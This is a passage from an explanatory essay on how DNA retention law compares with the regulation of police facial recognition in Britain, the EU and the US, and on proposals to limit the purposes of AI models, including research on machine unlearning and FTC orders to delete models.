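|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | California's law on victims' DNA | Searches for other purposes, if police obey | The same search, if a later law allows it |
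| Limits on measurement | CODIS markers that do not reveal appearance or disease | Learning those things from the stored profile | Familial searches, and new tests on any sample still in storage |
| Destroying the sample | Britain's six-month limit | Any new laboratory test of that sample | New searches of the profile, or taking another sample |

Rules on use are the most flexible because a legislature can allow a method in murder investigations and forbid it in shoplifting cases. But they depend on police obeying them and on someone noticing when police do not. In San Francisco, it took seven years for someone to notice.

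Limiting what a laboratory measures protects people better, because nobody can misuse information that does not exist. But it could not prevent familial searching, a new use of numbers the database already held.

Of the three, only destruction removes the possibility of new analysis of the sample. This makes it especially valuable against capability drift, which AI regulators also face, because nobody has to predict a new technique to prevent its use. But destroying the sample does not destroy the laboratory's data. In a 2026 press release, *Unsearchable gun DNA turned into lead resulting in conviction*, the software company Cybergenetics described using existing data from a gun to find an armed robbery suspect without retesting the evidence. A legislature that wants to rule out new analysis completely would also have to require laboratories to delete such data.

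Destroying suspects' samples also would not have prevented the Golden State Killer search, which needed only the killer's DNA from a crime scene and the profiles his relatives had uploaded. Few people would want police to destroy the evidence in an unsolved murder, because that evidence might free a wrongly convicted prisoner. Legislators therefore have to control the analysis of crime-scene DNA mainly through rules on use and measurement. A later legislature can relax those rules, as Maryland's did in 2024 and 2025.

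## 2012 to today: police facial recognition before and after specific laws

British police photograph most of the people they detain, usually on the same visit to the police station as the DNA swab. They must normally destroy the swab within six months, but no statute sets a deadline for deleting the photograph. The photograph has become much more like a DNA profile, because software can now compare it with the face of an unknown person.

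Facial recognition software is a form of AI that estimates whether two images show the same person. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the leading British ruling on the subject, describes how it works. The program finds a face in an image, measures its features and converts the measurements into a set of numbers called a biometric template. It then compares the template with others and gives each pair a similarity score. Whoever runs the system decides the minimum score, or threshold, that counts as a match. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people police are looking for but also flags more innocent people.

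South Wales Police set itself a limit of one false alert per 1,000. The force scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, so if the limit means one per 1,000 faces scanned, it could have wrongly flagged 500 people without exceeding it.

Police can search retrospectively, comparing a face from doorbell or shop footage with stored photographs, much as a laboratory compares a crime stain with stored DNA profiles. They can also use live facial recognition, which scans the faces of people passing a camera, often without their noticing, and compares them with a watchlist of people police want to find. DNA databases have no equivalent, because police cannot swab everyone on a shopping street.

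### Sixteen million searchable photographs

The Police National Database, which forces use to share intelligence, opened in 2010. By July 2016 it held over 19 million custody photographs, and police could search more than 16 million of them with facial recognition software, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Use and Retention of Custody Images* (2017). Many were repeat photographs of the same people. The software could make templates from pictures police already had, so they did not have to photograph anyone again. Destroying DNA samples prevents this kind of capability drift in DNA databases.

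Parliament could have regulated the retention of photographs in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, but the Act's retention rules covered only DNA and fingerprints. Seven weeks after it became law, the High Court ruled on photographs in *R (RMC and FJ) v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (2012). The case concerned two people whom police had arrested but never charged. Police arrested RMC, a middle-aged woman, after a confrontation with a community support officer who had stopped her for cycling on the pavement. They arrested FJ, a 12-year-old boy, on suspicion of rape.

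The Metropolitan Police kept RMC's and FJ's photographs under national guidance on police records, which set a minimum retention period of six years. RMC's photograph was not due for review for ten years, and police could keep FJ's until he was 100.

The force argued that the Strasbourg judges in *S and Marper* had objected to storing fingerprints partly because police searched them automatically on a national database. Lord Justice Richards did not think the ruling depended on that. The Strasbourg judges had compared fingerprints with photographs, since both identify a person. Richards found the guidance detailed enough to control officers' discretion, but it barely distinguished between people with and without convictions, which was much the same fault as in the old DNA rules. He declared the policy unlawful but did not order the force to delete the photographs. He gave it "months, not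 years" to write a new policy.

The Home Office published its review 56 months later. It recommended that people without a conviction be able to ask police to delete their photograph, and that police agree unless they had an exceptional reason to refuse. Convicted people would have to wait six or ten years before asking.

The review considered copying the DNA rules but decided against it. It argued that faces are less private because many people show them in public all the time, that police also need photographs for briefings and identity parades, and that a photograph becomes less useful as a person ages. It also said that forces would have to weed their collections by hand, at great expense.

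The argument about cost was the strongest, because most local police systems could not automatically delete photographs or distinguish convicted people from unconvicted ones, whereas the Police National Computer could already calculate when a DNA profile should expire. The argument about ageing works better as a reason for deleting photographs. Faces are visible in public, but a person who sees a stranger in the street cannot compare that face from memory with 16 million photographs.

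Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner criticizes plans for custody images database* reported that Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, wanted custody images to be deleted by default and police decisions to have more independent oversight. The Home Office admitted that the system for DNA and fingerprints was "significantly more advanced", according to a UK parliamentary committee report.

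Police did not reliably follow even the weaker policy. A later commissioner inspected 17 forces over two years and found that 11 did not review and delete photographs unless someone asked, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they’re cleared*. His successor, Tony Eastaugh, warned that police could still use millions of unlawfully kept photographs for facial recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*.

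### Passport photographs

Police have also searched photographs of people they never arrested. Liberty Investigates' *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* used a freedom of information request to count 391 such searches over five years. Most took place in 2023, when more than two thirds of the territorial forces in Britain ran at least one.

Police searches of passport photographs are use drift, since people supply the photographs to get a travel document. The searches also give police something close to the universal database that Lord Justice Sedley proposed for DNA. About 45 million people hold passports, equal to roughly two thirds of the population, and Parliament never debated whether to make all their photographs searchable.

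The searches were few, averaging 78 a year, but no statute limited them to cases police could defend, such as the search for a rapist whose face is on camera but not in police records. The policing minister at the time wanted to use the passport database for low-level crime too, according to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group.

### Why South Wales Police lost in *Bridges*

South Wales Police was the lead force for testing live facial recognition in Britain. It deployed the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, with watchlists drawn mainly from custody photographs. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside an arms fair in March 2018.

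Police on the shopping street were looking for 382 people wanted on warrants, one suspect in a serious crime, and 536 others, who were effectively everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The system produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, which led to two arrests.

Bridges relied on Article 8, and the outcome depended on whether the law was clear enough, a question that *S and Marper* had left open for DNA. The Court of Appeal concluded in August 2020 that it was not, because the rules did not say who could go on a watchlist or where police could put the cameras.

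The Data Protection Act 2018 required little more than a proper law enforcement purpose and a need to use the data. The national code on surveillance cameras set no criteria for watchlists. One of the force's own documents allowed it to add "other persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone who interested the police. Another described only the system's past use at all kinds of events, from concerts to indoor arenas, and did not limit where the force could use it next.

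However, the judges accepted that a police force's published policy can count as "law" under Article 8 if it limits officers' discretion clearly enough, so they did not require an Act of Parliament. A force that lost on this ground could therefore fix the problem by writing a better policy itself.

Bridges failed to show that the two deployments were disproportionate. His lawyers wanted the court to consider the effect on everyone whose face the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible, because the system deleted unmatched faces almost instantly, and that assessing the total effect was "not a question of simple multiplication". They also noted that he had challenged two particular deployments, not a general policy. This reasoning makes sense for a van that visits a street for a day, but it would be less convincing for permanent cameras, which could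 scan the same person every morning on the way to work.

The court did fault the force for not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although there was no clear evidence that it was. A public body has to check for bias itself, without waiting for someone to prove harm. But regulators still depend on being told what those checks find. In December 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* that it had only just learned of bias in a different system, the algorithm used to search the Police National Database, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

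### A clearer policy, without a new statute

The Metropolitan Police adopted a much more precise policy in September 2024. It allows live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where police have specific intelligence that a wanted person will be there. Its hotspot rules list five categories of people who can go on a watchlist.

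Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy. In February 2024 the system had matched Thompson to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. In April 2026, two High Court judges ruled for the police in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. They found that the policy adequately specified who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used, which South Wales Police's policy had failed to do in an earlier case.

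*The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) explains how the police define a hotspot. They lay a grid of hexagons over London and score each one on three years of crime data. Hexagons in the top 25% for their policing area qualify. The rule is clear enough to predict, but it ranks hexagons against each other, so roughly a quarter in every area will qualify however safe the area becomes. Police can also use their "operational experience" to choose hotspots, which the judges understood to mean the force's collective knowledge and not an officer's hunch.

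The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether London needs live facial recognition or uses too much of it. It also declined to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, calling this "speculation". The Metropolitan Police had finished a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon only the month before the ruling. British judges had taken the same wait-and-see approach to DNA samples in 2002 and 2004. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

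Police use of facial recognition grew during the legal disputes over it. Big Brother Watch counted ten forces that owned live facial recognition systems in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). Other forces can borrow them, as when Bedfordshire lent Cambridgeshire vans for use in Peterborough, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

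### The plan of 4 November 2026

The government now accepts that police use of facial recognition needs a specific law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) proposes one, along with a legal code of practice and an independent watchdog for current and future technologies. In extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, sex and race.

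The government's case for the technology rests largely on arrests. The Croydon cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. Across London, police credited live facial recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). These figures are more direct evidence than most of the DNA match figures, because each arrest means officers found a particular person. We do not know how many of these people police would soon have found anyway.

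The Home Office also cited a 10.5% fall in overall crime in the Croydon area compared with the previous year, and a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls. These figures are much weaker evidence, because crime may also have been falling elsewhere and the announcement gave no comparison with similar areas without cameras. The Danish researchers who studied DNA registration had to do much more to separate the effect of a policy from other changes.

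At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or the conditions of their registration. The other 79 were not arrested for a breach. Checking on convicted sex offenders in a large crowd is a reasonable police task, but it differs from finding someone who is wanted.

That difference matters because the government says the new law will ensure that the technology is "only used when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". Unless "wanted" has a very broad meaning, this would not cover a registered offender who is obeying the rules. The test is also looser than the example of a proper limit that the judges gave in *Bridges*, which was that officers must have reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist *will* be present. In a busy town centre, a wanted person *could*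 be present on almost any day.

Days before the announcement, The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) described Home Office documents that set out the use of live facial recognition for civil immigration enforcement and include safeguards. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistakes in immigration records could lead officers to stop the wrong people. A more accurate camera would not solve that problem, because it would correctly recognise someone whose record is wrong.

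Critics also disagree with the government about what the law should cover. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants it to apply to any tool that identifies people or infers things about them for law enforcement, whoever uses it, including the tax and benefits authorities. The government has moved some way towards this. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework will cover other public bodies as well as the police. It also says the framework should support the adoption of new surveillance technologies, so the law is meant both to help expand their use and to control it.

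William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, expects facial recognition to spread to ordinary camera networks, drones and body-worn cameras. He thinks Parliament must be able to add other technologies to the framework later. He also asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code of practice. Where they are placed will affect how easily a later government can weaken them. The same issue arose with DNA retention periods, which ministers first wanted to set by regulation.

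Webster was still waiting for the Police Reform Bill on 17 November. The bill would apply to England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). On 25 November MPs opened a broader inquiry into police technology, announced in the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). The government has already put £11 million into tripling the number of vans with live facial recognition, so MPs will be voting on whether to restrict a technology that police already rely on.

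### The EU's ban and Hungary's law

The European Union started from the opposite position. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, then lists exceptions. The prohibition has applied since February 2025. Police may use the technology only where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
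- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

These exceptions do not by themselves authorize police to use live facial recognition. A country must first pass its own law allowing live use, which can be stricter than the Act but not looser. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the results.

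This combines statutory authorization with a limit that a national parliament cannot remove. Britain had nothing similar when it expanded its DNA database, except the slow and uncertain prospect of a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights.

The EU's AI Act regulates facial recognition searches of recorded footage less strictly than live use. It generally requires approval within 48 hours, but not for a first attempt to identify a suspect from evidence linked to the crime. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, including those used for these searches. It did not propose changing the prohibition on live use.

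The distinction between live and later use of facial recognition mattered a great deal in Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that it considered a breach of child protection law, a measure aimed at the annual Pride march in Budapest. Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The bill also let police use facial recognition for all petty offences, including attending such a march. Parliament passed it a day after its introduction.

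A petty offence punishable by a fine is far below the AI Act's four-year threshold, so Hungarian police could not lawfully scan a march live to find people committing one. But under Hungarian law, police send an image to a forensic institute for comparison, and the government could argue that this is a later search rather than a live one. To prevent that argument, the AI Act counts identification after a short delay as live, though it does not define exactly how long a short delay is.

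Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advised Britain against copying the AI Act, whose safeguards it called vague at best and easy to get around at worst. The Hungarian case supports part of that criticism. But without the Act, opponents of the Hungarian law could have relied only on general privacy and data protection rules, which require a court to weigh each case.

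More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and police later said they would not penalise those who attended. Others may have stayed at home because they feared a fine. A surveillance power can discourage people from protesting even if police never run a search, and governments' arrest figures do not measure this effect.

### Immigration agents and state laws in America

The United States has no federal statute specifically governing police use of facial recognition. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that the immigration agency ICE had given its agents a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app compares the face with government photographs, including those that border officials take to check travellers' identities at airports and border crossings. Agents can now use those photographs to identify people on the street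 in cities such as Chicago.

404 Media also reported on an internal government document, which said that people could not refuse a scan and that the government would keep the photographs, even those of citizens, for 15 years. Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 over its immigration operations in the state. Their complaint said agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

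Officials can argue that a quick face scan may clear a citizen or legal resident whom agents would otherwise hold while checking documents. This benefit depends on the match being right and, if it is wrong, on agents believing the person's papers. The argument resembles the government's case for taking detainees' DNA, since the government calls both practices identification.

Several states have restricted how their police use facial recognition. Maine passed a law in 2021 that bans most government use but lets police request a search if they have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person committed a serious crime. Maryland's 2024 law lists the crimes for which police may use the technology and forbids arrests based only on a match. A false match had already led to a wrongful arrest in 2020, when software matched Robert Williams's driving licence photograph to shop footage and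 Detroit police arrested him for a theft he did not commit.

In 2021 Virginia adopted a pure form of statutory authorization, barring local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly allowed it. A year later the legislature allowed it for a list of purposes and set a minimum accuracy standard. The ban was brief, but police use became subject to conditions that might not otherwise have applied. None of these state laws governs federal immigration agents.

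### Which parts of DNA law carried over

Courts have applied the basic Article 8 test used for DNA to photographs, including the principle that police should not treat unconvicted people like convicted ones. European legislators have also used familiar limits, such as lists of serious crimes and approval by a judge. England and Wales, though, have not applied the most effective parts of their DNA regulation to facial recognition.

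| | DNA | Custody photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the retention rules | Act of Parliament | National guidance |
| Unconvicted people's data | Usually expires automatically | Many forces delete only on request |
| Original material | Sample normally destroyed within six months | Photograph kept |
| Biometrics Commissioner's power to order destruction | Yes, in national security cases | None |

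The first two differences depend on political will and money. Parliament could set retention periods for photographs and pay for systems that enforce them, as it did for DNA.

The third is harder to remove. Police can still use a DNA profile after destroying the sample, but a photograph is both the original material and the means of identification. If police delete the biometric template but keep the photograph, they can make a new template whenever better software appears. Keeping only the template would prevent an officer from comparing the two faces and noticing that the computer has matched the wrong person. As long as police need photographs, legislators have to limit whose photographs they may keep and when officers may search them.

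## 2021 to today: applying purpose limitation to AI models

If police delete a photograph, they can no longer search it, but facial recognition software that a company has already trained on it still works as before. The same is true of other AI models. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit the training data. After training, the developer can delete the data and keep, copy or sell the parameters.

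Purpose limitation may not cover a trained model, because the rule applies to personal data and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) excludes anonymous information. If nobody can recover facts about individuals from the model's parameters, a company can use the model for purposes those individuals never agreed to.

### A hospital's model in an insurer's hands

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the German philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier propose a way to close this gap. They start from an imagined case in which researchers at a public university hospital ask psychiatric patients to volunteer their medical records and voice recordings. The researchers use these to train a model that detects depression and anxiety from speech, and anonymise both the data and the model. They then sell the model to an insurance company, which runs it on recordings of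 people who phone its hotline to apply for a policy.

| Step | Does the GDPR apply? | What protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting recordings and training the model | Yes, until the data is anonymous | The patients agreed to medical research only |
| Storing, copying or selling the model | No, if the model is anonymous | Nothing in the GDPR |
| Scoring an applicant's voice | Yes | The applicant can refuse consent, but may then get no policy |

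The patients agreed only to research, but that limit no longer applies at the second step. The GDPR applies again at the third step, when the insurer processes the applicant's own data. However, the promise made to the patients does not help her, because she was never one of them. She would also struggle to prove what happened, since the insurer could build the hospital's model into a larger one that produces only a premium, without recording a prediction of depression.

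The hospital could also give the insurer the anonymised recordings to train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think this is realistic, citing reports that UK Biobank, a large British health research collection, shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

Reusing a model can affect more people than reusing a DNA profile, which can lead police only to one person and that person's relatives. The insurer can use the hospital's model on anyone whose voice it can record.

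### When a model counts as anonymous

The gap exists only if the model is anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted an opinion on this question. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes the board's view that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous. Under the board's test, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract training data about a person from the parameters or obtain it by querying the model. Some language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word, so a developer cannot assume that its model passes.

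If a model fails the test, the GDPR still applies to it, including purpose limitation. If it passes, the developer is largely free of these limits. The board also considered a model that a company had trained unlawfully and then made anonymous. It concluded that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation if that involved no personal data, so the unlawful training should not affect it. This gives the hospital an odd incentive to protect its patients' privacy, because doing so lets it sell a model trained on data about their illnesses more freely.

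The board excluded the compatibility of purposes from its opinion, so it did not say when a developer may reuse data collected for another purpose. It also left a lot to national regulators. Bird & Bird's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion.

Britain's regulator, the ICO, has been more direct about purposes. Its *Generative AI second call for evidence* treats training a model and building an application on it as different purposes, and an organisation has to specify each one. That helps while personal data is involved, but it does not bring an anonymous model back under data protection law.

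### Limiting the model as well as the data

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. The first would allow developers and users to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second would require anyone who trains a model on existing data to show what those purposes were and keep to them, even if the data is now anonymous. The first rule would stop the hospital from selling its model for use in insurance. The second would stop the insurer from training an insurance model on the anonymised recordings, though it could still obtain them.

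They would work roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer declares the model's purpose and checks that it fits the purpose for which the data was collected.
2. The developer assesses what else people could do with the model, including things it does not intend.
3. If any of those uses is high-risk, the developer registers the model with a public authority, which lists it in an open database.
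4. Anyone who later uses, changes or passes on the model must keep to the declared purpose.

The hospital might declare "medical care" as its purpose. In its assessment, it should find that insurers and employers would want the model, so it would have to register the model. A supervisor could then ask an insurer which models it uses and compare the answer with the database, without waiting for an applicant to complain.

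Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that the GDPR lets organisations judge for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), they argue that a democratically accountable body should decide which purposes are acceptable. Their proposal therefore combines purpose limitation with something close to statutory authorization.

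They point to the European Health Data Space, an EU law then close to adoption, as evidence that legislators can write such rules. The law lists the purposes for which organisations may reuse health records, and it forbids using them to deny people insurance or raise their premiums. It is a good precedent for the hospital case but less useful for technologies with many more possible uses than health records.

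A simpler kind of register would collect information without restricting how anyone uses a model. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that developers of the most advanced models tell governments about each model's size, training data, test results and functions before releasing it. They did not want licences or mandatory standards, but they did suggest requiring companies to check that any model they use is registered. This check could also help to enforce purpose limits, because an insurance company is easier to inspect than a file on somebody's computer.

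### Objections and replies

The proposal fits a model that detects depression much better than it fits a chatbot. People use the same general-purpose model to write letters, fix software and ask about a rash. If its developer declared its purpose to be "answering questions", the limit would exclude almost nothing, as was the case with "prevention and detection of crime" in British DNA law. A narrow purpose would forbid most of what people use the model for.

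The training data causes the same problem. Developers of large language models gather text from across the internet, and very few of its authors wrote it to train AI. Similarly, Funta and Kohlenz observe in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect sales and loyalty-card data to train models, but often want to reuse it that way. If regulators applied the two rules strictly, developers could use almost none of this material.

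Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept much of this consequence. They think general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk should also have limited purposes, which would rule out models with open-ended purposes. Legislators would list the permitted purposes, users and settings. This is consistent, but it would prohibit the leading chatbots in their present form, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier leave the list to later work. Limiting the products that companies build on a general-purpose model seems more practical. A hospital's appointment assistant has a purpose that a regulator can check, even if the model behind it has no such purpose.

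Another difficulty is that some developers publish their models' parameters, known as open weights, for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require developers of risky models to get the authority's permission before publishing. The authority could instead require hosted access, where the developer keeps the parameters on its own computers and lets approved users send queries. If the authority allowed publication, the model's declared purpose would still legally bind everyone who downloaded it.

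That would probably deter a European insurer, which is audited and could lose its licence. It would do little to stop an anonymous user or a company on another continent, and it comes too late for models already published. Hosted access would also prevent independent developers from adapting the model freely, although the authors expect outside researchers to be able to examine it for risks.

Reuse can also do a lot of good. Suppose doctors discover that the hospital's model picks up early signs of Parkinson's disease. Nobody could have declared that purpose before training, since nobody knew the model could do this. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that "basic research" would be a valid purpose, so scientists could still explore data without knowing what they will find. Putting a discovery into practice would require a new review. They also argue that limits can increase the supply of data,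 because without them, patients who fear insurers may stop volunteering theirs.

A researcher at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, likewise concluded that purpose limitation does not obstruct innovation, because it leaves organisations enough room to adapt it to their own projects. Biega and Finck cite experiments that lend some support to the view that companies can manage with less data, since adding more improved a system's performance by smaller and smaller amounts. But they also warn that using less data can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

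The replies about research are persuasive for a hospital, though neither side has measured how many useful projects a review would delay or stop. Much would depend on the wording of each purpose. A purpose worded as "medical care" would cover the Parkinson's discovery automatically, while "detecting depression in adults" would not. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that people can state a purpose broadly or narrowly, so whoever approves the wording will in practice decide how strict the limit is.

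### "Intended purpose" in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies on purposes, but uses them to decide which safety duties apply. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as described in the system's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. If the intended purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider must manage risks, check the training data, keep records and arrange for human oversight.

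Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on these duties. The high-risk list includes pricing life and health insurance, so an insurer that took a system built to study patients' speech and used it to set health premiums would have to meet the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help by providing information, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

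This is a useful check on use drift because it makes someone responsible for the new use. But it does not forbid the change, and it applies only if the new use is on the list. The insurance entry, for example, covers life and health policies but not car insurance. Providers of high-risk systems must document why their training data was originally collected, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that the new use need not be compatible with that purpose. They also object that the provider defines the intended purpose, and so might describe a system misleadingly to keep it off the list.

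Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation unless the models pose a systemic risk. None of these providers has to confine its model to one purpose.

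Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Adapting a model to a very different job can take far less than that, so a company would not take on a model provider's duties just because it had changed what the model is for. The finished product may still be high-risk.

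### What the amendments change

The Commission's proposal to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the Commission expected the package to save €5 billion by 2029. Only one of the package's two main parts is law.

The AI Act part took effect in July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest starting date for the listed uses, which include insurance pricing. The insurer in the example therefore has more time before it would have to meet a provider's duties.

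The other part would amend the GDPR. On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want a new article confirming that developers may use personal data to build and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Developers relying on this basis do not need consent, but the GDPR requires them to weigh their interest against people's rights. Many already rely on it, and the data protection board accepted in 2024 that they can, but lawyers have disputed this. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, so the text could still change.

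Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the governments, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A month earlier, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had warned that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). His group, noyb, called the governments' decision "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It also said the governments had "passed" the change, although they had only agreed on their negotiating position.

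Schrems's warning goes further than the proposal, because a developer with a legal basis must also respect purpose limitation. A shop with a legitimate interest in training a model would still have to ask whether that use was compatible with the reason it collected its customers' data. However, the Commission's original draft would have weakened purpose limitation too, by treating reuse for scientific research as automatically compatible and defining research broadly enough to include work with commercial aims.

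The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have put more information outside purpose limitation. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments rejected that change and kept the existing definition. Their new article would make it easier to put personal data into a model, but it would not restrict what a company does with an anonymous model afterwards, which is the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close.

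### Removing one person from a model

The British government could delete unconvicted people's DNA profiles because each one is a separate record, but the influence of a person's data on an AI model is spread through the model's parameters and mixed with the influence of everyone else's.

A very simple model shows the difference. Suppose a hospital stores only the average speaking speed of 100 patients, 150 words a minute. One patient, who spoke at 51 words a minute, asks the hospital to remove her. Deleting her recording does not change the average, but the hospital can correct it if it still knows her speed:

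(100 × 150 − 51) ÷ 99 = 151

Large neural networks, like those behind chatbots, have no such formula. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, and each step depends on the earlier ones, so nobody can simply subtract one person's contribution.

The reliable way to remove a person's data from a model is to delete the data and train the model again from the beginning. This can be very expensive for a large model, and Biega and Finck listed the expense and environmental impact of removing personal data among the main practical obstacles to data protection in AI. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues found a way to reduce the amount of retraining. They divided the training data into separate groups, trained a small model on each and combined the models' answers. If a developer uses ten equal groups, removing one person means retraining about a tenth of the system.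 But each small model learns from less data, which can make the combined system less accurate, and the developer has to divide the data before training.

Most research on machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Tests suggest that these methods often hide information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues studied language models after unlearning that was meant to remove knowledge of particular texts while preserving the models' other abilities. The models retained 21% of that knowledge on average. After the researchers rounded the parameters to fewer digits, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that they often rounded to the same values as the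 originals.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found a similar weakness. Models retrained on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts. A regulator who only asked the model questions could therefore wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

Stronger methods exist, but they require more computing power. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the version that had undergone unlearning. At the method's strongest setting, the copy resisted recovery as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, but producing it took 60% to 80% as much computing power as that retraining. The tests used small-scale language and arithmetic tasks, so the saving may differ for a commercial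 model.

Even if unlearning perfectly removed the psychiatric patient's data from the hospital's model, the model would still have learned from the other 99 patients how depression sounds, and an insurer could use it on her voice. Unlearning can enforce her right to have her data removed, but only a limit on the model's use would prevent it from being used to score her or anyone else.

### Ordering a company to delete the whole model

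American regulators have avoided having to separate one person's influence from a model by making companies destroy the entire model. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC said Everalbum had used faces from its customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology, and had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face templates it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with its users' photos.

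The FTC had included algorithms in a 2019 deletion order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook data, but the company was already bankrupt. The FTC has used the remedy several times since Everalbum. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, agreed to delete the system's images and the models derived from them, and to stop using such systems for security for five years.

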